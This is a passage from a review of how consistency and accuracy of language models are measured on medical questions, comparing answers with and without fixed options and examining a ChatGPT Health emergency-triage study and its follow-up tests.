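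This is the basis of *semantic entropy*, a measure of how widely a model's answers are spread across different meanings. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced it, and Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, used it to detect answers that are wrong and change arbitrarily from run to run. They asked each question ten times, had a model test the answers for entailment in both directions, and grouped those that passed. If *p*ᵢ is the share of answers in group *i*, then

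semantic entropy = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ

The entropy is zero if all the answers share one meaning. For ten runs, it is 0.80 (with natural logarithms) if the answers split into groups of seven, two and one, and 2.30 if they all differ. Raw agreement for the 7–2–1 split is 49%, because 22 of the 45 pairs match. The original method weights each answer by the probability the model gave it, which many services do not reveal, but Farquhar and colleagues found that counting answers worked about as well.

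With few runs, semantic entropy makes a model look too consistent, because some of its rarer answers have not appeared yet. Raw agreement between pairs does not have this bias. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, correct for the missing answers with a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have not yet seen. In its simplest form, the estimated number of distinct answers is

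(groups found × runs) / (runs − groups found only once)

For the 7–2–1 split, this gives 3 × 10 / (10 − 1) = 3.3. On a set of biomedical questions, their full correction reduced the mean squared error of ten-run estimates from 1.64–2.04 to 0.69–0.83, depending on the model. They used an estimate from 100 runs as the true value.

Mutual entailment also separates answers that differ only in detail, which is a bigger problem for clinical replies. Farquhar and colleagues describe a question about when a television service launched, where some answers were "1 October 1998" and another was "1998". The full date entails the year, but the year does not entail the date, so the method indicated uncertainty where there was none. Similarly, "FOLFIRINOX" entails "chemotherapy" but is not entailed by it. *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (2024) found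 that adding a correct example to an answer, or giving the same facts in a different order, can also prevent two answers from matching.

In *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) tested standard entailment tools on 1,000 pairs of correct answers in which one was much longer than the other, for example a three-word reply naming Paris and a full sentence identifying it as France's capital. The average score was only 0.29. For comparison, *Agentic AI-based Framework for Mitigating Premature Diagnostic Handoff and Silent Hallucination* (2026) requires a score of at least 0.7 in both directions to group differently worded diagnoses together.

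That framework also divides the entropy by the maximum possible for the number of groups found. A model that splits its answers evenly between two diagnoses then scores 1, and so does a model that splits them evenly among ten, although the second is much less consistent.

Comparing replies in pairs also requires many tests. Ten replies form 45 pairs, so testing every pair in both directions takes 90 tests per case, or 9,000 for 100 cases. Long replies add work because they contain many claims and may agree on only some of them. For short biographies, Farquhar and colleagues had to split each text into separate claims, write questions that each claim would answer, and have the model answer those questions again. A tester can avoid most of this work by asking the model to end its open reply with one sentence stating its main recommendation.

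### Text similarity scores

A sentence encoder is a model that turns a text into a list of numbers. Comparing the lists for two texts gives a similarity score, usually on a scale where 1 means identical. This takes little compute because the encoder processes each reply only once. But texts about the same topic get high scores even when they contradict each other.

Hoche and colleagues created 1,000 contradictory pairs by changing only the key fact in correct answers. The average embedding similarity within a pair was 0.91. "Operate before chemotherapy" and "operate after chemotherapy" would probably also score high. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) groups replies by embedding distance instead of entailment before calculating entropy, so the quality of its groups depends on the encoder.

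Similarity scores tend to count different advice as the same, which raises the measured consistency of open answers, while entailment tends to count the same advice as different, which lowers it. A tester scoring the same replies could therefore find that adding a list of options lowers consistency under similarity scores but raises it under entailment.

Hoche and colleagues trained an encoder to read the question together with the answer and focus on the fact in dispute. Existing uncertainty measures detected wrong answers better in 120 of 126 tests when they used this encoder. The encoder was trained on general-knowledge questions, so a tester would first have to check it on clinical replies.

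### Comparing numbers directly

If the answer is a number, a program can measure how far two runs differ, so neither fixed options nor an adjudicator is needed. Meyer, Schömig and Streichert (2025), in *ChatGPT and reference intervals*, asked three older OpenAI models for the normal range of many laboratory values in a 30-year-old man or woman. The prompt specified a format (lower limit, upper limit, unit) but did not list permitted answers. Over five days, the researchers sent 726,000 requests, 100 at a time for each value and sex.

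They measured consistency with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. The median was 26.5% for the lower limit and 15.8% for the upper limit. GPT-3.5 Turbo's median for the upper limit was nearly four times GPT-4o's. Asking the models to choose from three or four ranges would have hidden much of this variation.

Still, only 246,842 replies, about a third, were analyzed. The researchers dropped 75 laboratory values, which accounted for 410,645 requests, because fewer than 80% of the replies for each used the same unit notation. Scoring therefore depended again on exact matching, this time of units. Some replies used "liter" and others "litre", and one invented unit was the "pictogram". Another 8% of all replies did not follow the format.

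Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that this probably removed the values on which the models varied most, so the true inconsistency may be greater. They suggest that future studies convert the units. A program could accept a fixed list of spellings, convert the values to one unit, and report the remaining replies as failures.

The coefficient of variation also exaggerates small differences near zero. Lower limits of 0.1 and 0.3 differ by a factor of three but may mean the same to a doctor. For clinical use, it is better to decide in advance how large a difference would change a patient's care, and count two numbers as matching if they differ by less than that.

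### How to check an adjudicator

The tester needs an estimate of the adjudicator's error rate on the replies in the test, whether the adjudicator is a person or a model. The procedure below combines the methods of Xiao and colleagues and Philipp and colleagues, with some additions for comparing formats.

1. Write rules for staged plans, conditional answers and replies that fit no category. Try them on replies to other questions, revise them, and then leave them unchanged. Xiao and colleagues used 70 such replies for practice.
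2. Remove model names, run numbers and anything else that reveals the source, and shuffle the replies. Include some explanations from the fixed-options runs with the chosen label deleted. If the adjudicator often assigns a different category from the one the model chose, either the adjudicator is making errors or the explanation does not support the choice.
3. Draw part of the sample at random and a larger part from hard replies, such as those that mention two treatments, contain conditions, or receive different categories when the adjudicator reads them twice. Philipp and colleagues took 80% of their questions from those on which no model had matched the reference exactly.
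4. Have two clinicians code the sample independently, without seeing the adjudicator's decisions. A third clinician codes the replies on which they disagree. In the German benchmark, a further physician's ratings settled 91.6% of 2,770 unresolved answers. The rest stayed unresolved, which is better than forcing a decision.
5. Report how often the two clinicians disagreed before the third stepped in, how often the adjudicator differed from the final codes, and which categories it confused. If the clinicians often disagree with each other, the categories may be unclear.

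A sample with many hard replies exaggerates the overall error rate, so the tester has to weight the results by each group's share of all replies. Suppose 200 of 2,000 replies are hard, and the clinicians check 100 hard and 100 easy ones. They find errors in 20% of the hard replies and 2% of the easy ones. The error rate in the sample is 11%, but the weighted rate for the whole test is 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 2% = 3.8%.

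The tester can then put this error rate into the formula for two categories. Suppose measured agreement for open answers is 0.78 and the adjudicator's error rate is probably between 4% and 8%. True agreement would then be between 0.83 and 0.90. If the same model reached 0.88 with fixed options, adjudicator error alone could explain the difference.

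## What happens when the same questions are asked with and without options

In *Can multiple-choice questions really be useful in detecting the abilities of LLMs?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) tested whether answers become more consistent when options are given, by asking the same questions several times both with and without options. GPT-3.5 was somewhat more consistent on open questions than on multiple choice, which goes against the idea that options inflate consistency.

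### Five runs in each format

Li and colleagues drew 100 questions from CARE-MI, a Chinese collection on the care of mothers and infants. The multiple-choice version offered four options and allowed no explanation, so the model could give little more than a letter. The open version asked for a one-sentence answer. The researchers asked each question five times at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1, then sorted the open answers by hand into groups with similar meanings.

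Their consistency score for one question is

*K* = (size of the largest group + sum of (size − 1) over the other groups) / number of runs

For five runs, this simplifies to (6 − number of different answers) / 5. The table compares it with raw agreement, calculated here for the same patterns.

| Answers in five runs | *K* | Raw agreement |
|---|---|---|
| AAAAA | 1.0 | 100% |
| AAAAB | 0.8 | 60% |
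| AAABB | 0.8 | 40% |
| AAABC | 0.6 | 30% |
| AABBC | 0.6 | 20% |
| AABCD | 0.4 | 10% |
| ABCDE | 0.2 | 0% |

The score does not account for how many runs gave each answer, so a 4–1 split counts the same as a 3–2 split. Open answers did better even though the score slightly favours multiple choice. Five runs with four options must repeat at least one answer, so *K* cannot fall below 0.4, while with open answers it can fall to 0.2.

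Answers were fairly consistent in both formats, and raising the temperature to 1 made little difference. The paper plots these results only for GPT-3.5, and its text does not state how much the formats differed.

The study has other limits. It tested GPT-3.5, which is several generations old. One-sentence answers leave out most of the details, such as doses and conditions, that could differ between longer replies. Errors in sorting the open answers by hand could also have raised or lowered their score.

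The multiple-choice result is still surprising, because GPT-3.5 strongly preferred certain option positions. When Li and colleagues swapped the first two options in a separate test on CARE-MI, always keeping the right answer last, the share of GPT-3.5's wrong answers that fell on the first option rose from 41% to 83%. A preference like that should have made repeated runs in one order agree more often, but it did not. One possible reason is that the model had to name a letter at once, without writing anything that might settle a close choice, though Li and colleagues did not test this.

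Later studies often repeat questions in only one of the two formats. *Evaluating Small Open LLMs for Medical Question Answering* (2026) reports ten runs of open medical questions on five models. The wording varied a good deal, but the average similarity in meaning between runs was 0.94 to 0.97 for every model. Similarity scores can be high even for contradictory answers, which averaged 0.91 in the test by Hoche and colleagues, so a score of 0.95 alone does not show that two replies give the same advice. The two studies' scores may not be on the same scale.

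### One question in seven forms

Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026), in *ReMedQA*, asked 11 models about 3,150 medical exam questions, each in seven forms. One was the original question with four options, and another was an open version. The other five changed the options:

- the right answer always came last
- the options had no labels
- Roman numerals replaced the letters
- the model had to pick the three wrong options
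- "None of the provided options" replaced the right answer

A language model matched each open answer to one of the original options. The researchers then calculated two scores for each tested model. ReCon is the share of questions on which the model gave the same answer in all seven forms, right or wrong. ReAcc is the share it answered correctly in all seven.

| Model | Average accuracy | ReCon | ReAcc |
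|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 84.4% | 62.8% | 58.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81.7% | 61.2% | 54.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.0% | 50.7% | 45.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.2% | 39.8% | 35.8% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 57.1% | 20.0% | 14.8% |
| MedGemma-4B | 52.1% | 6.2% | 3.3% |

ReCon is a very strict measure of format sensitivity. Each model answered each form only once, so ordinary variation between runs also lowers the score. A model that gives its usual answer in 95% of runs, regardless of form, would give that answer in all seven forms only 70% of the time (0.95⁷). The real loss is probably smaller, because variation tends to concentrate on a few questions. This variation matters more for the reasoning models, such as GPT-5-mini, which ran at their default temperature while the others ran at zero.

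A single difficult form can also lower both scores. ReAcc cannot exceed a model's accuracy on its hardest form, which was the one whose options left out the right answer. GPT-5-mini answered 64.1% of those questions correctly and MedGemma-4B only 5.9%. MedGemma's ReAcc of 3.3% is therefore weak evidence of how it handles open questions.

Comparing the open answers with one other form of the question at a time is a better way to measure the effect of options. Cocchieri and colleagues found that the open answers matched best when the options had no labels and worst when the right answer was missing. This suggests that labels themselves add some instability, although each form was run only once, so the difference could be due to chance.

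For up to 10% of open answers in a dataset, the adjudicator found no clearly matching option. The paper describes these answers as excluded from ReCon in one place and counted as inconsistent in another. A reader would need to know which rule applied before comparing these scores with others.

### Kappa for some questions, quality scores for others

Cekic, Kumru and colleagues (2026) tested both formats in *Large Language Models for Traumatic Dental Injuries Across Web‐Based and Mobile‐Based Interfaces*, but with different questions for each. They asked four chatbots the same ten yes–no and ten open questions about dental injuries on five consecutive days in May 2025, through both the website and the phone app.

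The researchers calculated Fleiss' kappa for the yes–no answers. Qwen2.5-Max had perfect agreement (1.0) on both interfaces. ChatGPT-4o scored 0.556 on the website and 1.0 in the app, and DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.751 on the website and 0.419 in the app. For the open answers, two dentists rated the quality of each reply, and the researchers calculated an intraclass correlation (ICC) from the ratings. An ICC is the share of the variation in scores that comes from one source, such as differences between questions. The ICCs for overall quality ranged from 0.00 to 0.42.

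The figures do not show that yes–no questions made the chatbots far more consistent. The open questions were different ones and may have been harder. The measures also differed, since kappa reflects whether the answer changed and the ICC uses only the quality ratings. Two replies with opposite advice could both be rated 4 out of 5, and two with the same advice could be rated 3 and 5 because one cites a guideline.

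All 16 published ICCs equal the variation between days divided by the sum of that variation and the unexplained remainder. If the table's columns are labelled correctly, a high ICC means that quality changed more from day to day, the opposite of how Cekic and colleagues interpret it. The 0.42 for Qwen2.5-Max in the app would then be the least stable result for overall quality, although they call it the most consistent. A labelling error in the table could also explain the pattern.

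Consistency also differs among closed formats. In *Performance and limitations of four large language models in genetic counseling*, answers to true–false questions matched between sessions 86% to 95% of the time, depending on the model. They were no more consistent than answers to single-choice questions, which matched 93% to 95% of the time, even though answers are more likely to match by chance when there are only two options. Here too, the formats used different questions.

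### What options do to accuracy

There is much more evidence on accuracy, and it shows that options can help a model find the right answer. *From Small to Large* describes a test of twelve models on 2,576 questions from two exam collections and a set of practice cases, with and without the four choices. Average accuracy fell from 82.3% with the choices to 50.9% without them. It fell for every model, with drops ranging from 24 points for GPT-5.6 Luna to 40 points for MedGemma 4B, a small medical model.

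Lucky guesses explain only part of the drop. If a model knows some answers and guesses the rest at random from four options, a score of 82.3% means it knows about 76.4% of the answers. Guessing then accounts for about 6 of the 31 points, which leaves about 25 for other causes.

Answer options can help a model by cueing the correct answer and by letting it rule out wrong ones. The options also contain information about which one is right. When Cocchieri and colleagues removed the question and showed three strong models only the options, the models still chose the correct one about 40% to 50% of the time, well above the 25% expected from guessing.

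Options also clarify what kind of answer a question requires. In *To Err is Human, How About Medical Large Language Models?*, Yim, Fu and colleagues (2024) removed the options from US licensing questions. One question asked for the mechanism behind a patient's disorder. The expected answer was a deficiency of a particular hormone, but GPT-3.5 answered "Kallmann syndrome", a diagnosis that can involve that deficiency. A list of hormone problems would have made it clear that the question required a mechanism. The model may have known the mechanism even though its answer was marked wrong.

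#### The same models in two studies

The accuracy gap varies widely between studies. Three models appear in both *ReMedQA* and *From Small to Large*, and the table compares the results for two of them. Its *ReMedQA* figures are for whichever form with options gave the highest accuracy.

| Model | Study | With options | Without options |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | *From Small to Large* | 84.0% | 56.8% |
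| GPT-OSS-120B | *ReMedQA* | 87.1% | 83.3% |
| MedGemma 4B | *From Small to Large* | 78.8% | 38.8% |
| MedGemma 4B | *ReMedQA* | 64.6% | 69.9% |

Removing the options lowered MedGemma 4B's score by 40 points in one study and raised it by 5 in the other. The question sets partly overlap, and *ReMedQA* includes some easier questions. These differences cannot explain why the same model's score moved in opposite directions, so the cause is probably how the researchers asked and scored the open questions.

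The studies differ partly in how they worded the questions. Cocchieri and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rewrite each question so that it made sense without options, and dropped those it could not convert, including about a quarter of the Indian entrance exam questions. *From Small to Large* withheld the choices but left the questions unchanged. One of them asks for "the true statement" about a particular milk tooth, which has countless correct answers without a list of options. This may be why the Indian questions showed the largest average drop, 36 points. But GPT-4.1 could not convert only 14 of the 1,273 US licensing questions, and accuracy on the US questions still fell by 29 points.

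The models may also have reasoned less about the open questions in *From Small to Large*. MedGemma 27B used about 1,600 tokens per question with options and about 180 without, including the prompt. Many of the questions describe a whole patient case, so 180 tokens leave room for only a brief answer. The two MedGemma models and Qwen 3.5 9B had the largest losses and also the largest falls in token use, about 90%. Longer multiple-choice prompts explain some of that fall, but the published totals don't show how much because they combine prompts and replies. Cocchieri and colleagues, by contrast, told models without built-in reasoning to think step by step.

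The papers also scored open answers differently. In *From Small to Large*, Claude Sonnet 5 compared each open answer with the official one, and an independent veterinary expert agreed with 49 of 50 decisions. In *ReMedQA*, the adjudicator saw all four options and matched the answer to one of them, so a vague answer could get credit for being closest to the right option. If no option matched, a second model could still accept the answer as medically correct.

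Bayarri-Planas, Gururajan and Garcia-Gasulla (2025), in *Pareto-Optimized Open-Source LLMs for Healthcare via Context Retrieval*, had the model DeepSeek-R1 reword 1,272 US licensing questions as open-ended questions and score the answers. Accuracy fell for all seven models they compared, by 6.6 to 29.8 points. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell least, and the researchers acknowledge that it may have favoured its own answers.

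Medical training seemed to help in that study. Llama 3.1 8B lost 29.8 points, but a version with further medical training lost only 11.7. In *From Small to Large*, however, the medical models lost more than any others. Both findings come from a few models, and neither supports a general rule about medical training.

#### Options and human candidates

Medical educators have long worried that the answer options in exams give candidates cues. *Use of very short answer questions compared to multiple choice questions* describes one alternative, the very short answer question, which candidates answer in one to four words. Sam, Hameed and colleagues (2016) tried this format with 266 medical students, partly because doctors at work have no list of choices (*Validity of very short answer versus single best answer questions*). Sher, Arshad and colleagues (2026) describe it as a way to reduce cueing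 while still letting a computer mark the answers (*Very short answer questions vs. multiple choice questions in health professions education*).

*An experimental comparison of multiple-choice and short-answer questions on a high-stakes test* cites two educators, Schuwirth and van der Vleuten, who summarised earlier comparisons. They accept that options give cues, but conclude that the format has less effect on what a test measures than people tend to think.

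This work cannot show whether models answer consistently. Educators usually call an exam reliable if its scores would rank the candidates in much the same order another time. They rarely ask one student the same question five times in a row, because the student would remember the first answer.

### Why an accuracy gap does not prove a consistency gap

A model whose accuracy falls 31 points when the options are removed may still be just as consistent. For example, it could answer a question correctly in every run with options and give the same wrong answer in every run without them.

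The agreement formula shows that accuracy reveals little about agreement. A model with the average accuracies from *From Small to Large* would have 100% agreement in both formats if it gave one fixed answer to each question, always right on some and always wrong on the others. Its agreement would be lowest if it were equally unsure about every question and spread its wrong answers as widely as possible.

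| Format | Accuracy | Lowest possible agreement | Highest possible agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four options | 82.3% | 0.823² + 3 × 0.059² = 69% | 100% |
| Open | 50.9% | 0.509² = 26% | 100% |

The ranges overlap from 69% to 100%, so consistency could have fallen, stayed the same or risen with the same drop in accuracy. The researchers used a temperature of zero and did not report repeated runs, so their data cannot rule out any of these possibilities.

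Accuracy and consistency can also change separately. All three models that Li and colleagues compared were more accurate with options than without, but GPT-3.5 was less consistent with options. In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, the medical model Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B answered each multiple-choice US licensing question ten times. Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 0.7 lowered its accuracy only slightly, from 71.7% to 70.1%, but the share of questions on which it always gave the same answer fell from 88% to 60%.

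Accuracy studies are still useful for a consistency test because they show that options change what a model answers. Testing whether options also make the answers more repeatable requires asking the same questions several times both with and without options, as some of the triage researchers did.

### Are the consistent answers correct?

Workum, Volkers and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative evaluation and performance of large language models*, tested five models on exam questions for intensive care doctors. They chose 100 questions at random, asked each one ten times at temperature zero, and called a model consistent on a question if at least eight answers matched. The counts of right and wrong answers below are calculated from their published percentages.

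| Model | Consistent questions (of 100) | Consistently right | Consistently wrong | Share of consistent answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 100 | 81 | 19 | 19.0% |
| GPT-4o | 96 | 85 | 11 | 11.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 93 | 71 | 22 | 23.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 92 | 75 | 17 | 18.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 74 | 50 | 24 | 32.4% |

Mistral Large was consistent on every question and wrong on nearly one in five. GPT-4o was consistent on 96 questions and wrong on 11 of those. With so few questions, the true error rate for GPT-4o's consistent answers could plausibly be from about 6% to 19%. The definition of consistency is also generous, since an 8–2 split counts as consistent even though only 64% of answer pairs match. Workum and colleagues used fixed options for every question, so their results do not show whether consistent errors would be as common in open answers.

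Even so, an answer that changes between runs is more likely to be wrong. In *GPT-4o and OpenAI o1 Performance*, the two models answered 176 questions from a Spanish exam for medical specialists twice. Both scored at least 90%, so most of their first answers were right. But all four answers that GPT-4o changed had been wrong the first time, as had five of the six that OpenAI o1 changed.

An older test shows that this warning sign works better for some models than for others. Yim and colleagues asked each of four models every US licensing question five times, with five answer options and the temperature at or near zero.

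| Model | Same answer in all five runs | Accuracy on those questions | Accuracy when two answers appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 89.6% | 85.2% | 39.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 97.3% | 65.2% | 25.3% |
| PaLM 2 | 98.6% | 40.3% | 36.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | 99.5% | 41.5% | 40.0% |

GPT-4 was the least consistent of the four models and by far the most accurate. A changed answer was a strong sign of error for GPT-4 but told readers almost nothing about Llama 2's accuracy, partly because Llama 2 changed its answer on only 0.5% of questions. Yim and colleagues did not repeat the open questions, and an annotator checked only 50 open answers per model, so their results cannot show whether the models were more consistent with or without options.

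When the researchers ran the questions at six temperatures from 0 to 1, consistency became a better indicator of correctness for the weaker models. Llama 2 gave only one answer across the runs on 74.5% of questions, and it was right on 46.8% of those. When it gave two different answers, it was right 29.0% of the time. Much of the model's uncertainty had not been visible at temperature 0.

Li and colleagues found a weaker link between consistency and accuracy. The correlation was 0.32 for multiple-choice questions and 0.416 for open questions, so consistency explained about 10% and 17% of the variation in accuracy. They advise against relying on consistency to improve a model's performance. Yim and colleagues describe consistency and accuracy as well correlated and suggest repeating a question with small changes to find uncertain answers. The recommendations are compatible, because inconsistency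 can flag a doubtful answer even though a consistent answer may still be wrong.

The link between consistency and accuracy can also reverse when a tester compares models instead of questions. Among the small models trained to follow instructions that Hariprasad tested with reworded questions, Gemma 2 was the most consistent and the least accurate, with 33.0% to 43.5% correct depending on the question set.

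## Emergency triage: one set of cases, several answer formats

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a section of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Within days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested whether it told people to go to hospital when they needed to (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). In 51.6% of its responses to emergencies, it recommended less urgent care than was needed, an error called under-triage. A second team later gave the same cases to six other models in four formats, and under-triage ranged from 17% to 50%.

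### The original test

Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote two versions of each of 30 scenarios, one with only symptoms and history and one that added measurements such as blood tests and vital signs. They made 16 variants of each of these 60 vignettes (short written cases) by changing the patient's race and sex, and by adding or leaving out a misleading remark, such as a friend's view that the symptoms were nothing serious, and an obstacle to care, such as limited insurance. They sent each of the 960 prompts once, in a new conversation.

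The prompt, printed in the paper's supplement, offered four options:

- A: stay at home and keep an eye on it
- B: see a doctor in the coming weeks
- C: see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours
- D: go to the emergency department now

The prompt required ChatGPT Health to write an explanation of up to 150 words, choose one letter and state its confidence. The model had to use only the information in the message, and to pick a letter even if it would normally ask a question first.

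Three physicians set the correct level from published guidelines and agreed closely (kappa 0.90). For half of the vignettes, they accepted either of two neighbouring levels. In the other half, ChatGPT Health chose correctly in 93.0% of responses when the answer was B and 76.9% when it was C, but in only 35.2% when it was A and 48.4% when it was D. According to the authors' replies in the peer review file, the model's stated confidence did not predict its accuracy after they accounted for differences in vignette difficulty.

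### What the emergency figure rests on

Only four vignettes had D as the single correct answer. They describe two patients, a 36-year-old with an asthma attack and a 23-year-old with diabetic ketoacidosis (DKA), a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. All the under-triaged responses recommended C. The last column, calculated from the counts in the supplement, shows the share of pairs among the 16 variants that agree on whether the case is an emergency.

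| Vignette | Under-triaged responses | Agreement between variants |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma, with measurements | 13 of 16 | 0.68 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 15 of 16 | 0.88 |
| DKA, with measurements | 5 of 16 | 0.54 |
| DKA, symptoms only | 0 of 16 | 1.00 |
| All four | 33 of 64 | 0.77 |

Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 errors. Testing two other emergencies could easily have produced a very different percentage. When Ramaswamy and colleagues tested stroke, anaphylaxis, bacterial meningitis and a torn aorta, ChatGPT Health chose D in all 128 responses. Pooling the two sets would give 33 errors in 192 responses, or 17%. The researchers conclude that ChatGPT Health recognises textbook emergencies but misses those where the danger lies in how the illness will develop. This is plausible, but it is based on only two illnesses.

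The 16 prompts differed, so the last column doesn't measure consistency. For DKA with measurements, four of the five under-triaged responses were for a Black patient and one was for a white patient. Because each variant was run only once, it is impossible to tell whether race affected those answers or whether ChatGPT Health's answers would have varied anyway. Across the whole study, race had no statistically significant effect.

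The peer review file shows that one referee raised several of these points before publication. The referee objected that most variants had little effect, so the 960 prompts were a less demanding test than one would expect from their number. The referee had earlier proposed letting the model answer in its own words and then sorting the replies into the four levels. The authors answered that they had chosen the fixed format deliberately, because it makes the results reproducible and leaves less room for subjective interpretation. They accepted that it might change how much the model hedges, and added this to the paper's limitations.

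Little of this reached the public. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), the announcement from the researchers' hospital, reported that ChatGPT Health under-triaged more than half of the cases that needed emergency care but handled textbook emergencies well. It did not mention that the under-triage figure came from four vignettes or that the model had to answer by choosing a letter. An OpenAI spokesperson told Pulse, a British magazine for general practitioners, that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health.

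### One asthma case, 25 runs per format

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues tried to measure how much of the error came from the format. In their first study, they ran 17 of their own scenarios, drafted by language models under a physician's direction, five times each on five models. Accuracy was 63.6% with the restrictive prompt and 70.1% when the models received an ordinary patient's message and could answer freely.

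To find out which restriction mattered, the researchers changed one part of the prompt at a time in an asthma case and a DKA case. GPT-5.2 was right in five of ten runs when it had to answer with a letter. The score stayed the same when they also forbade clarifying questions, capped the length or told it to use only the information provided. When it could answer in its own words, it was right in all ten. They then ran the asthma case 25 times per format.

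The table shows how often each model recommended emergency care, which was the correct answer. The figures in brackets show the raw agreement on "emergency or not", calculated from those counts. The middle column combines the letter answer with the original study's other restrictions.

| Model | Letter | Letter with all restrictions | Open question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 of 25 (0.72) | 1 of 25 (0.92) | 25 of 25 (1.00) |
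| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 25 (0.62) | 12 of 22 (0.48) | 25 of 25 (1.00) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 25 (1.00) | 0 of 25 (1.00) | 25 of 25 (1.00) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 of 25 (1.00) | 23 of 25 (0.85) | 25 of 25 (1.00) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 25 (1.00) | 25 of 25 (1.00) | 25 of 25 (1.00) |

For GPT-5.2, the 25 runs form 300 pairs. The four emergency answers form 6 matching pairs and the other 21 answers form 210, so agreement is 216 / 300 = 0.72. For Gemini 3 Flash, agreement is (15 + 171) / 300 = 0.62.

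The fixed options lowered consistency for two of the five models. Gemini 3.1 Pro was perfectly consistent within each format but gave opposite answers in the two. With GPT-5.2, adding the remaining restrictions raised agreement from 0.72 to 0.92 because the model was wrong more often, with correct answers falling from four to one.

Scoring answers as "emergency or not" reduces four urgency levels to two, and Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not publish which other letters the models chose. If Gemini 3.1 Pro spread its 25 answers evenly over the three less urgent options, its agreement on the exact letter would be only 0.31. The estimates are also imprecise because they rest on 25 runs. The 95% interval for GPT-5.2's agreement when answering with a letter runs from about 0.55 to 0.88, and even a model that recommends emergency care in all 25 runs could have a true agreement as low as 0.77.

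Kappa isn't useful for a single case, because the model's overall mix of answers is then the same as its mix for that patient. For GPT-5.2, expected agreement would be 0.16² + 0.84² = 0.73, slightly above the observed 0.72, so kappa would be about −0.04. For the open replies, observed and expected agreement would both be 1, so kappa would be undefined (0/0).

The asthma case is also unrepresentative of the other scenarios. Gemini 3.1 Pro's asthma answer reversed completely between formats, but its accuracy across all 17 scenarios hardly changed (with open answers, it was 2.9 points lower in one wording and 1.8 points higher in another). Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right about asthma in both formats, but its overall accuracy rose the most with open answers, by 11.8 and 17.6 points.

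In a different asthma case, the model that did worse when answering with a letter was the other one. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 all 16 variants of the original study's symptoms-only asthma vignette, using that study's exact prompt. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care every time, while Claude Opus 4.6 did so only seven times.

### Sixty cases in four formats

The second study used the basic variant of the original 60 vignettes, in which the patient is a white man and there is no misleading remark or obstacle to care. Fraile Navarro and colleagues rewrote each vignette as a message a patient might type, keeping the facts. A physician checked the rewrites, and the researchers replaced eight of them. Six models then received both versions of each vignette, both with lettered answer options and as an open question.

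Two language models served as adjudicators for the open replies. The last column covers only the four emergency vignettes.

| Wording of the case | Required answer | Accuracy | Emergency under-triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, explanation and confidence | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Open | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's message | Letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |
| Patient's message | Open | 78.7% | 50.0% |

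Across all 60 vignettes, accuracy differed by less than six points between formats. With the original wording, removing the options made almost no difference. With the patient's message, choosing a letter raised accuracy by 5.7 points, too much to attribute to chance if each answer is treated as independent. Four models improved by 4 to 13 points, while the two Gemini models changed by less than two.

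The results for the emergency vignettes changed much more. With the patient's message as the prompt, under-triage was 21% when the model answered with a letter and 50% when it did not. The next table shows how many responses recommended emergency care, with both figures where the adjudicators' counts differed.

| Vignette | Original, letter | Original, open | Patient's message, letter | Patient's message, open |
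|---|---|---|---|---|
| DKA, with measurements | 12 of 12 | 6 of 6 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| DKA, symptoms only | 12 of 12 | 1 or 5 of 6 | 12 of 12 | 3 or 6 of 12 |
| Asthma, with measurements | 12 of 12 | 5 or 6 of 6 | 12 of 12 | 7 or 8 of 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 4 of 12 | 1 of 6 | 2 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

With the original prompt, all of the six models' under-triage (16.7%) came from the symptoms-only asthma vignette. In the original study, ChatGPT Health under-triaged one of the same four basic-variant prompts, or 25%. That study's 51.6% is not comparable because it pools all 16 variants.

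The 50% error rate for open replies is close to the 51.6% but does not replicate it, because the errors are different. Nearly a third of the under-triage labels in the open format (15 of 48) came from the symptoms-only DKA vignette, which ChatGPT Health had answered correctly in all 16 variants.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues also tried a longer instruction with the patients' messages. They asked the model to reason like a frontline clinician, to distinguish how serious a condition is from how soon the patient needs to be seen, and to choose among emergency department, urgent care, routine appointment and self-care. With one run per case, accuracy ranged from 66.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 90.0% for GPT-5.3 Instant, the highest score in the paper. The list of options may have contributed, since "urgent care" fits a patient who needs same-day care better than "24 to 48 hours" does. The researchers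 changed the list and the instruction together, so their results cannot separate the two effects. Their first scoring program also misread replies containing formatting marks, which produced false reports of over-triage.

### Conditional answers

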